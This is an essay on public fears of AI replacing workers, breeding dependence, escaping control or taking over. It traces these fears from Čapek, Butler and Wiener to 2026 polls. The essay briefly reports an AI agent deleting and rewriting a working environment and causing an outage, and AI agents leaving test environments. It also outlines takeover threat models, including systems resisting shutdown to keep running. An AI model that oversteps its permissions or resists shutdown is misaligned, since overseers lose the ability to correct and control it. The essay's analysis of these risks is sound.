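# Fears of robot takeover and loss of human control

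## Five fears that go by one name

Fear of robot takeover is the worry that machines will displace, command or overpower the people who made them. It is at least as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, about manufactured workers who revolt. It has become a matter of public policy only recently, as artificial intelligence (AI) has moved into offices, warehouses and government departments. Economists now argue about how many jobs AI will eliminate, and computer scientists argue about whether people could stop an AI system that worked against them. In everyday speech, people tend to treat these two arguments as one.

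Suppose a lorry driver at a parcel firm comes home and says that the robots are taking over. The driver means several things. The firm has ordered self-driving lorries and will soon need fewer drivers. A routing program decides the order of the stops and the length of the breaks, and pay depends on the number of parcels delivered. After four years of following the program's directions, the driver can no longer plan a round with a map, and neither can the younger staff in the dispatch office. Last winter the program kept sending lorries towards a closed bridge, and nobody at the depot knew how to make it stop. The driver has also read that AI systems might one day stop people from switching them off, and wonders what will happen when such systems run every depot in the country.

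These five complaints each depend on a different claim. A takeover would bring a loss of control, but any of the other four claims could be true on its own.

| Fear | The claim | Who holds power if it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Machines will do people's work and leave them without income or use. | The employer, or whoever owns the machines |
| Subordination | People will end up serving machines or taking orders from them. | Usually the employer who set the machine's targets |
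| Dependence | People will lose the skills and judgement they would need to manage without machines. | The machine's supplier, or nobody |
| Loss of control | People will no longer be able to correct, redirect or stop an AI system, or the systems that run their society. | Possibly nobody |
| Takeover | AI systems with goals of their own will gain decisive power over humanity against its will. | The AI systems |

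Some evidence suggests that people hold these fears separately. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) put 63 statements to 1,151 adults and applied factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. The statements fell into nine groups. Anxiety about losing work to AI formed one, and fear of a "cybernetic revolt", in which autonomous systems dominate people, formed another. The groups correlated modestly to moderately, so the fears overlap but are distinct. Part of this separation comes from the method, since the statements came from existing scales that already treated the fears as distinct. But the same nine groups also fitted the answers of 345 respondents whom the researchers had held back as a check.

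*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* draws on 300 works of fiction and nonfiction to sort the fears differently, pairing each with a hope. It pairs the hope for a life free of work with the fear of redundancy, and the hope for power over others with the fear of an uprising. Control links each hope to its fear. The other two fears, that people will lose their identity and that they will have no more use for one another, have less to do with who holds power. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) counted 86 distinct fears in a sample of the US public, many of them unrelated to machines taking over, such as deepfakes of public figures and of relatives' voices.

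### Who would hold the power

The remedy depends on the last column of the table. If a self-driving lorry replaces a driver, the gain goes to the firm, which no longer pays the driver's wages, and a union can bargain with the firm or a government can tax it. Subordination works in a similar way, though it feels different to the driver. The routing program issues the instruction, but a manager chose what the program should maximise. The running example in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is an imagined delivery company that brings in routing and payment algorithms that tie drivers' pay to the number of items delivered. The drivers, whose dispute is with the company, form a union in response.

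Dependence shifts power towards whoever supplies the machine. A parcel firm that can no longer plan its own rounds must accept the supplier's next price rise. If the supplier's staff also rely on software they do not fully understand, it becomes hard to say who holds the power.

People can lose control without anything else gaining it, though intuition suggests otherwise. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so control always belongs to someone in particular and exists at a particular level. If a driver steals a loaded lorry, the driver is in control and the company has lost control of that delivery, but it may still be running the rest of its business well. When the routing program kept sending lorries to the closed bridge, the depot lost control of its lorries, but the program gained nothing.

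This definition is very broad, and its proponents accept that it covers events far older than AI. Most writers on the subject mean something worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus, even on whether the loss has to be irreversible. They propose grading cases by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as human extinction would be. The closed bridge is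 a deviation, and an event of that size does not prove a claim about strict loss of control.

A takeover is the only case in which the machine itself clearly holds the power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises an awkward case in between. It argues that a great deal of power could pass to AI systems because they would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee. An owner would then keep the legal title to the business and the profits but have little say in what the business did. Debate about AI and the economy has mostly been about a different possibility, that AI will concentrate power in a small group of people.

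### Robots, models and agents

A robot is a machine with a body, such as a self-driving lorry or an arm that lifts boxes in a warehouse. A routing program has no body, and most of what people now call AI is also software. The distinction affects who has reason to worry, because replacing a driver takes a robot, while software alone could replace a dispatcher. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed household work by robots among the things AI could not do, although software was already writing and correcting computer code.

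A conventional routing program follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as sending a lorry by the next shortest road if a bridge is closed. When the program goes wrong, someone can find the faulty rule and rewrite it. An AI model is also software, but its behaviour comes from data and feedback rather than from rules written line by line.

Developers begin with a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run vast quantities of text, images or sound through the network. A language model, for instance, predicts the next fragment of a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model goes through billions or trillions of examples over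 weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, people or automatic checks score the model's outputs, and further adjustments make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Training produces an enormous list of numbers, none of which corresponds to an instruction such as "obey the depot manager". Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour or repair a fault by finding the line of code that caused it. This leaves room for misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. An AI system can have "goals of its own" without feeling or wanting anything in the human sense, if it keeps steering towards an outcome that nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues likewise define the capabilities that bear on loss of control by a system's outputs and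 their effects, and assume nothing about consciousness.

A model by itself responds to a request and stops. An AI agent is a model that receives a task and tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's files, and takes many steps on its own to complete the task. Software feeds the result of each step back into the model, which then produces the next step. An agent can therefore act in the world, and it can do damage without gaining any power. Chin and colleagues cite an outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business in December 2025. An agent deleted and rewrote a working software environment, and Amazon lost control of a service for more than 13 hours without anyone taking it over.

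### How common a fear is, and whether it is right

A fear has a frequency (the share of people who hold it), a strength (how heavily it weighs on them), and a claim behind it that may or may not be accurate. Opinion polls measure frequency and sometimes strength, but they cannot measure accuracy. Many people can share a mistaken fear, and a fear held by very few can be accurate. In January 1986, very few people feared that a rubber seal would destroy the space shuttle Challenger. Warnings about the seal had reached NASA, which launched on a cold morning anyway, and the seal failed.

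Fear of an event can help cause it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy: customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Fear can also prevent an outcome if it leads people to act in time. A forecast about AI may therefore be wrong simply because it leaves out the public's reaction to AI.

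The feeling of having lost control can also change greatly without any change in the facts. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment that randomly gave people different texts and compared their answers. In the comparison group, whose text had humans doing the government's work, 45.4% reported feeling a lack of control, compared with 81.6% of those whose text drew attention to dependence on AI. The second group may be judging better if they have just learned of a real dependence, but the percentage alone cannot show whether anyone has lost control.

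Many surveys also leave unclear which fear they are measuring. A respondent who says AI is worrying could be thinking of their pay or of human extinction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. The largest group, 99 studies, dealt with AI in general rather than a particular use. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, hardly appeared in the empirical work.

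### From lost work to lost control

Replacement, dependence and loss of control are separate fears, but they can describe stages of one process. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out such a process, in which automation first displaces workers across whole sectors. AI-managed operations then set a pace that others can match only by using more AI, and every gain in efficiency deepens the dependence. In the end, people are at the edge of their own economy and AI systems have effective control. This happens without a rebellion, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

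Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason this might happen. Economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people's labour, and they would depend on it less as machines took over the work. They call this outcome gradual disempowerment.

Neither link in the chain is automatic. At the parcel firm, replacement leads to dependence if the last dispatcher who can plan a round by hand retires without a trained successor. A more careful firm would keep a few people in practice. Dependence can also develop without anyone losing a job. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI support.

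People can depend on a system and still control it. Whole countries depend on their electricity grids, but engineers can repair a grid and regulators can change how it runs. Dependence becomes loss of control when nobody is left who can tell what the system is doing wrong, or when stopping it would do more harm than anyone will accept.

Jedlička objects that accounts of this kind show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, where every feedback makes the danger worse. In reality, workers strike, voters demand laws, and trends can reverse. Kulveit and colleagues answer part of this objection. They argue that firms and officials who hold out against AI will lose ground to those who do not, and that companies that profit from AI will spend some of the profit on shaping policy and opinion. The disagreement is therefore about whether organised resistance can outweigh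 the competitive penalty for holding back, which arguments about what AI models can do will not settle.

Takeover would lead to the same end by a separate route that requires no job losses. Bengio and colleagues say it would require three things: an AI system capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use its capabilities in that way, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Such a tendency might arise because gaining resources and staying switched on are instrumental goals, meaning that they help with almost any other goal. Replacing workers with AI can provide the opportunity. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI systems into higher-stakes work and give them wider permissions. A parcel firm that has dismissed its dispatchers has probably already given its software access to the lorries, the customers' addresses and the payroll, so a misaligned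 agent there would not need to break in to reach them.

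## How stories and scientists joined the worker to the rebel

The robots in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in January 1921, are cheap labour before they rebel, and much of the first act is about what they cost. The word "robot" came from *robota*, the Czech term for the forced labour that a serf owed a lord, as Alexander (2026) explains in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*. Fear of replacement and fear of takeover can both come from that idea, because a free worker cannot compete with a serf on price and a serf has a reason to revolt.

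### Čapek's cheap workers

In the English stage version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), a scientist named Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like living matter. He spends ten years building an artificial man, who lives for three days. A younger Rossum, an engineer, then starts again, leaving out whatever does not help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. The resulting robots are made of flesh, not metal, and their great advantage is that they need very little. When the play opens, a robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food.

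Busman, the company's business manager, explains that any factory without robots will soon go under. Alquist, the builder, objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin, the general manager, agrees, but thinks this is good news. He says that within ten years robots will produce so much that goods will be practically free, and people will live only to perfect themselves.

The second act takes place ten years later. In the first revolt, human workmen in America rose against the robots over jobs and smashed them. The workmen's opponents gave the robots guns to put the revolt down, and governments then turned robots into soldiers.

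Meanwhile, women have stopped having children, apparently because people are no longer needed. Universities petition for limits on robot production, but the company's shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering more robots. Nobody dares to demand a halt. Gall, the company's head of research, says people would stone anyone who did, because it is so convenient to have robots do the work. In the terms of the previous section, people have lost control of the system before the robots try to take it over.

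The robots' revolt comes last. Their manifesto orders robots throughout the world to kill all mankind, spare the factories, railways and raw materials, and return to work. They kill everyone except Alquist, whom their leader, Radius, spares because he works with his hands as robots do. Radius makes Alquist, the last man alive, the robots' servant and tells him to build for them.

While they wait for the attack, the managers argue about its cause. Gall confesses that he secretly made some robots more irritable at the request of Domin's wife Helena, who hoped that robots would not hate people if they were more human. Busman replies that Gall changed only a few hundred, about one in a million. He blames the number of robots, which he says was set by demand. A more careful maker could have prevented the revolt if Gall's changes caused it, but no single maker could have if the cause was the number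 of robots. Čapek leaves this open, since Radius is one of Gall's altered robots but has millions of ordinary ones to command.

Alexander reports that Čapek saw *R.U.R.* as a comedy about the industrial fever of the time, when managers were trying to remove every wasted motion from factory work, though critics have long read it as a warning against technology. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) calls the play the first science-fiction story of a machine rebellion and connects it with the labour conflicts of its day. The manifesto supports that reading, since it addresses the world's robots much as Marx and Engels had addressed the world's workers. The robots rebel as workers might, out of pride and hatred of a master. Čapek had to give them those feelings to make the plot work, so the play is poor evidence about what real machines would do. But its account of why nobody stops production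 does not depend on the robots' feelings.

### Butler's well-kept humans

Almost sixty years earlier, the English writer Samuel Butler had described the end of human supremacy without a revolt. He was living in New Zealand and, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 he published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in the Christchurch newspaper The Press under the name Cellarius.

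Butler's letter applies evolution to machinery. Machines had developed from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than any animal had changed. People kept and improved the machines that served them best, and this shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. People were also making machines more self-regulating, and Butler thought this would one day do for machines what intellect had done for humanity.

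But machines need fuel, repairs and someone to build them, so more and more people would spend their lives looking after them. Eventually, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would probably live well, since the machines could not reproduce without them. Butler was partly joking (he imagines a "fertile union between two steam engines"), but he describes a serious mechanism, in which people hand over power because they want better machines, without any machine having to want it. The argument about gradual disempowerment is the modern form of this idea.

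Butler ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. That does not follow, because Butler showed only that people could not do without their machines, and they might still have been able to redirect them.

The two writers also disagree about whether machines' need for people would protect them. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly for that reason. Čapek's robots need people just as badly but kill them anyway, and discover too late that Helena has burned the only instructions for making robots, in the hope of closing the factory. A year after their victory, the robots have dug a billion tons of coal and have no room left for all they have made. Eight million of them have died, and the survivors cannot make new robots.

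### Wiener's warnings

People who built or designed the machines brought the idea into science. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 a large industrial company asked him for advice on automatic control. He refused and wrote instead to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union.

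*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) describes the machine that the company could have built. A small, cheap, fast computer would take readings from thermometers, photoelectric cells and other instruments, and use them to move shafts and other equipment. Sensors would report the shafts' positions back to the computer so that it could correct its errors. Manufacturers could mass-produce the computer because new instructions on tape would adapt it to different jobs. Wiener thought this would undoubtedly lead to a factory without employees, with machines replacing human judgement as they had long replaced human energy.

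Wiener expected a crisis within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war drew workers out of the factories. He argued in the letter that anyone who competes with slaves, human or mechanical, must accept the working conditions of slaves. He thought refusing the company would only delay matters, because others would soon have the same idea. He offered to support the union if it chose either to take part in making the machines and secure the profits for labour, or to try to suppress the idea altogether. He repeated the warning to the public in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, forecasting unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke".

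The file of letters in the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) runs to 1952, but *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* finds that Wiener's offer to the union led to no coordinated planning. His forecast was right about the machines but overestimated unemployment. The first industrial robot went into use at a General Motors plant in 1961, and more than a million factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. But Alexander notes that American manufacturing employment did not peak until 1979, thirty years after the letter.

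Wiener (1960) returned to the subject of slavery in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, this time from the owner's point of view. An owner wants a slave who is obedient and intelligent enough to help, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome had dominated less intelligent masters. Intelligence makes a mechanical slave a threat to both the worker it replaces and the owner it serves.

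Wiener was defending Butler against people who thought a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. His counter-example was a program that played checkers (draughts). It scored each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with its own weight. From time to time it paused to review past games and work out which weights would have fitted the ones it had won. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had written the learning method but had not chosen the resulting weights.

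The other danger was speed, because the owner of a fast machine may not know that it needs stopping until the damage is done. In the same way, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even with good brakes. Wiener's example is a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned to stop it. A machine that had learned war from a badly scored war game might win by the game's scoring and destroy the country it was defending. Wiener advised making certain, before starting such a machine, that its target is what its owner really wants.

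Both machines do what someone asked for, without rebelling, and cause harm because the request doesn't match what the person wanted. Wiener had shown how people could lose control of a machine that felt no hatred. The paper does not explain why such a machine would resist correction once its owner noticed the problem, though a takeover would seem to require that resistance also.

Wiener never accepted Domin's promise of a life of leisure. The Marginalian (2019) quotes his late book *God & Golem, Inc.*, in which he says the future will be a harder and harder struggle against the limits of our own intelligence, not "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on us.

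### Machines that design machines

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, moved from lost jobs to lost control in a single passage of *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a 1951 lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. As *Irony with a Point* describes it, Turing first said that intellectuals would be afraid of losing their jobs to thinking machines. He then said that such machines would soon outstrip people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler expanded his 1863 letter. Superior ability might make it possible for machines to take control, but Turing did not say what would lead them to do so.

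I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, gave a reason to expect the change to be sudden. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" (passage reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

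In Good's argument, the worker who is replaced is the engineer. Given his definition, it is hard to deny that the machine could design a better one. The intelligence explosion is doubtful, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or might depend on experiments and factories that more thinking can't speed up. If Good was right, though, people would lose the protection Butler was counting on, which was that machines could not reproduce without human help. Čapek's robots also needed that help, but Good's machines could at least design their own successors.

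### Asimov's objection

Isaac Asimov, who wrote many of the best-known robot stories of the mid-twentieth century, disliked the assumption that a creature must turn on its maker. He called this fear the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel about a scientist who makes a living being and then abandons it. He argued that engineers who build a dangerous machine also build in safeguards, which in his stories are the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

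According to Goode, the stories were meant to excite readers about intelligent machines while reassuring them that science could avert a catastrophe. The laws only partly address the fear of robots in general, because they don't cover work. Robots could obey all three and still take every job in a town. People in Asimov's fiction worry about being replaced as well as dominated.

Asimov's first law can go wrong even when safety is the only concern. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots must serve people and guard them from harm, and they do this so thoroughly that people have to give up almost everything they do, since nearly any activity carries some risk. The problem is the same as in Wiener's bottle factory, except that the goal is human welfare instead of bottles. Asimov also could not have known that today's AI models would have no line of code in which to write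 such a law.

### Four hopes and their fears

Čapek's plot is typical of a much larger body of writing. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, the survey of 300 works, names each hope and the fear that goes with it.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
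| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

*R.U.R.* contains two of the pairs of hopes and fears. Domin offers ease, and people become obsolete. Governments use robots to dominate one another, and the robots rise up. In both pairs, whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on who controls the robots. An uprising requires that nobody controls them, but obsolescence requires only that most people don't. Even perfectly obedient robots could leave most people idle and poor if the shareholders kept the proceeds, and Alquist suspects that dividends are all the shareholders care about.

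A survey of books and films measures what writers have imagined, which may differ from what the public fears. A 2019 UK survey asked the public about the four fears directly. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* argues that the ideas in such stories can still influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI, even when they have little to do with the real technology.

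### What films changed

Film-makers kept Čapek's rebellion but gradually dropped the labour market that had led to it. Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) was still about the oppression of workers. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship's computer, HAL, murders crew members. In *The Terminator* (1984), an AI system called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity to preserve itself, and in *The Matrix* (1999) the machines have already won. Goode finds the same plot in the three later films, in which a machine becomes conscious, rebels, and becomes something its makers did not intend. Some films deal with class, but Goode judges that the genre as a whole has focused more on what makes people human than on inequality.

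The films made three features of the story familiar: malice, human-shaped bodies and open war. *R.U.R.* has all three, but Butler and Wiener used none of them. Butler's letter described people gradually spending more of their time maintaining machines. HAL is a partial exception among the films, since it appears only as a red light and a voice. The three features may owe more to the needs of cinema than to any view about machines, because an actor can play a robot and a war makes a good climax. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this tendency "good story bias".

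Several scientists have complained about the result. Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, said that films like *The Terminator* did not fit what researchers understood about how AI systems are built. The physicist Stephen Hawking said that the real risk was competence, not malice, and gave the example of someone who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam without hating ants. Both took the danger of advanced AI seriously but objected to how the films explain it.

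Goode is more forgiving, and argues that people need vivid stories to take part in a debate about such a technical subject. But people can also use the same stories to shut the debate down. Journalists use Skynet as shorthand for the threat from advanced AI, and others use it to mock anyone who thinks there is a threat.

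## How many people hold each fear

Most Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and most also expect it to eliminate jobs. Which fear ranks highest depends heavily on how the pollster asks. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a lorry driver in rural Minnesota who worries most about job losses, including his own. He pictures self-driving lorries driving the motorway day and night. He also mentions *The Terminator* and says he can't control where AI is going. Depending on the question, a pollster could count Theusch as afraid of job loss, robot takeover or loss of human control.

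### The American polls of September 2026

AI was prominent in the news during the autumn polls. AI agents had left their test environments over the summer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026).

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Another 25% had little or no concern. Because the question uses the words "could potentially", even someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can still agree. The question also doesn't specify the source of the threat, which might be an AI system with goals of its own or a government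 that uses AI to design a weapon.

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more: 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Since 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of adults must be concerned about human survival but more worried about people misusing AI. The share who fear a takeover is therefore probably below 73%. It is probably above 33%, because respondents had to pick one danger and many may fear both.

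The polling firm Public First asked 2,064 adults a blunter question for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Headlines reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, but the figure falls to 37% without the "moderate" group. The poll didn't define "moderate" in numbers, so some respondents may have called a risk moderate that others would call small.

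CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This wording is closer to describing a takeover than Quinnipiac's survival question, which doesn't make the machine the source of the harm. But an AI model could harm some people without gaining power over humanity, so the result doesn't show how many people expect a takeover.

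The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, instead asked 2,140 adults about their priorities on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half rated technological innovation that highly, so respondents were not simply approving every aim on the list. However, people can want the government to keep AI under human control without expecting a disaster.

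An earlier poll, which YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025, asked 1,770 adults about loss of control and destruction separately. SmarterArticles reports that 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. At least a tenth of the sample therefore thought that loss of control was likely but destruction was not. These people may have in mind something like Butler's well-kept humans or a long series of accidents, or they may have no definite outcome in mind.

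### Four ways of asking

Whether replacement or takeover ranks higher as a fear depends on how pollsters ask the question. When people rate one fear at a time, both get high numbers. In March 2026, six months before it asked its survival question, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs.

Other pollsters have people choose between fears. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes a survey in which voters chose whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or falling out of human control. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave 1,128 adult citizens a list of eleven dangers, including nuclear war and a zombie apocalypse, and let them pick up to three as the likeliest causes of human extinction. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) instead had 1,087 adults speak into a microphone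 about how they felt about AI.

| How people answered | Takeover, loss of control or extinction | Lost work |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one fear at a time (Quinnipiac University Poll, March and September 2026) | 73% concerned about human survival | About 70% expect fewer jobs |
| Choosing between two (Foundation for American Innovation) | The less common choice | The more common choice, as part of economic disruption |
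| Picking up to three from a list (YouGov, August 2025) | 16% chose robots or AI | Not on the list, which covered causes of extinction |
| Speaking freely (Slingshot Strategies, March–April 2026) | Not among the three commonest worries | Among the three commonest, with lack of regulation and the erosion of truth |

Asking people to choose from a list has the most striking effect on the results. In August 2025 only 16% picked AI, which came fifth behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic and an asteroid. Two months later, 53% told the same pollster that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Opinion could hardly have changed that much in two months. Respondents to the first poll could choose only three threats, while those in the later poll could call AI likely to destroy humanity even if they thought nuclear war was likelier.

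None of the four methods is right for every purpose. Asking people to rate a fear on its own is the best way to find out how many hold it at all, but it also counts people who had never thought about the danger until the pollster mentioned it. A forced choice shows which of two fears is stronger, but not how strong either is. Free answers record what people already have in mind, which favors job loss because most people know what it looks like. They might also miss people who fear extinction but are embarrassed to bring it up. Still, a few people in Slingshot's survey said unprompted that even the builders of AI did not seem to be in control of it.

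Smaller changes in wording can matter too. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). When another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The surveys took place at different times, so some of the difference may be a change in opinion, but naming a specific technology probably makes the danger easier to imagine.

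The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to how likely an event is or how bad it would be. A homeowner may be concerned enough about fire to buy insurance without expecting the house to burn down. Similarly, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned about it because the loss would be total.

Offering a "not sure" option seems to have little effect on the share of people who say AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said "too quickly" in February and 16% chose "not sure". AP-NORC's September poll found almost the same share, 64%, although nearly everyone else in it said the pace was either about right or too slow. Those two answers drew 27% and 8% in the AP-NORC poll, compared with 19% and 2% in Pew's. People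 who would have liked to say "not sure" apparently chose one of them instead.

### Work and dependence

Different pollsters get similar answers about fear of replacement. YouGov's August 2025 survey found that 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, and only 7% expected the reverse. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 51,993 Americans and found that 64% were concerned about job loss. Together with Quinnipiac's seven in ten, these results suggest that roughly two-thirds of Americans expect or fear that AI will take jobs, though far fewer workers are worried about their own.

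Anthropic's survey is also one of the few to measure concern about cognitive dependency, the fear that people will come to rely on AI for their thinking. This concern stood at 56%, only eight points below job loss, though it gets much less attention in films and politics.

People seem to fear dependence on AI without having noticed much of it in themselves. YouGov asked in August 2025 how people's daily activities outside work would change if they could not use AI. 13% thought life would be harder, 18% thought it would be easier, and 51% expected no difference. AI has spread since then, so the 13% figure is probably out of date. People also judge their own dependence poorly, because they may not notice that they have lost a skill until the software fails.

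Subordination is the hardest of the five fears to identify in these results. The AP-NORC question about human control may partly measure it, but a respondent who wants AI "under human control" could be thinking of a rogue agent, a chatbot that gives bad advice, or a program that sets the pace of work in a warehouse.

### How heavily the fear weighs

A common fear can have little influence on what people do. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Exactly 25% thought extinction from AI was likely but did not list AI as a top issue, so more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely put at least two other issues ahead of AI.

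Some of these people probably don't really believe what they told the pollster, since clicking "likely" takes a second and commits them to nothing. But the title's claim that they "don't care" goes further than the evidence. Some may care about AI but, when they can name only two issues, choose more immediate problems such as the cost of food. Others may care a good deal and see no use in voting on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, a larger share than trusted either party over the other.

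Using AI also doesn't prove that a person is unafraid of it. SmarterArticles reports that in the Yahoo News survey, 53% of respondents expected AI to destroy humanity, while 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it. These positions are consistent, because one person who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool without making humanity any safer.

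Jain's 27% is also about half of the 53% in the Yahoo News survey seven months earlier. But the two polls sampled different groups (registered voters and all adults) and asked different questions (whether humanity would go extinct and whether AI would destroy it), so the gap is not good evidence that fear fell sharply. If anything, other surveys from 2026 suggest that it grew. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

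### Before 2026, and in Britain

Fear of AI was already growing before the events of 2026. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. The question does not mention jobs, control or survival, so the results don't show which fear is behind the increase.

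Series like Pew's are uncommon, as most surveys of attitudes to AI capture a single moment, according to Our World in Data. When pollsters have repeated their questions, different fears have not always moved together. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March 2025, while the share of people who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry had fallen. This suggests that fear of takeover is not just an exaggerated form of fear for one's job.

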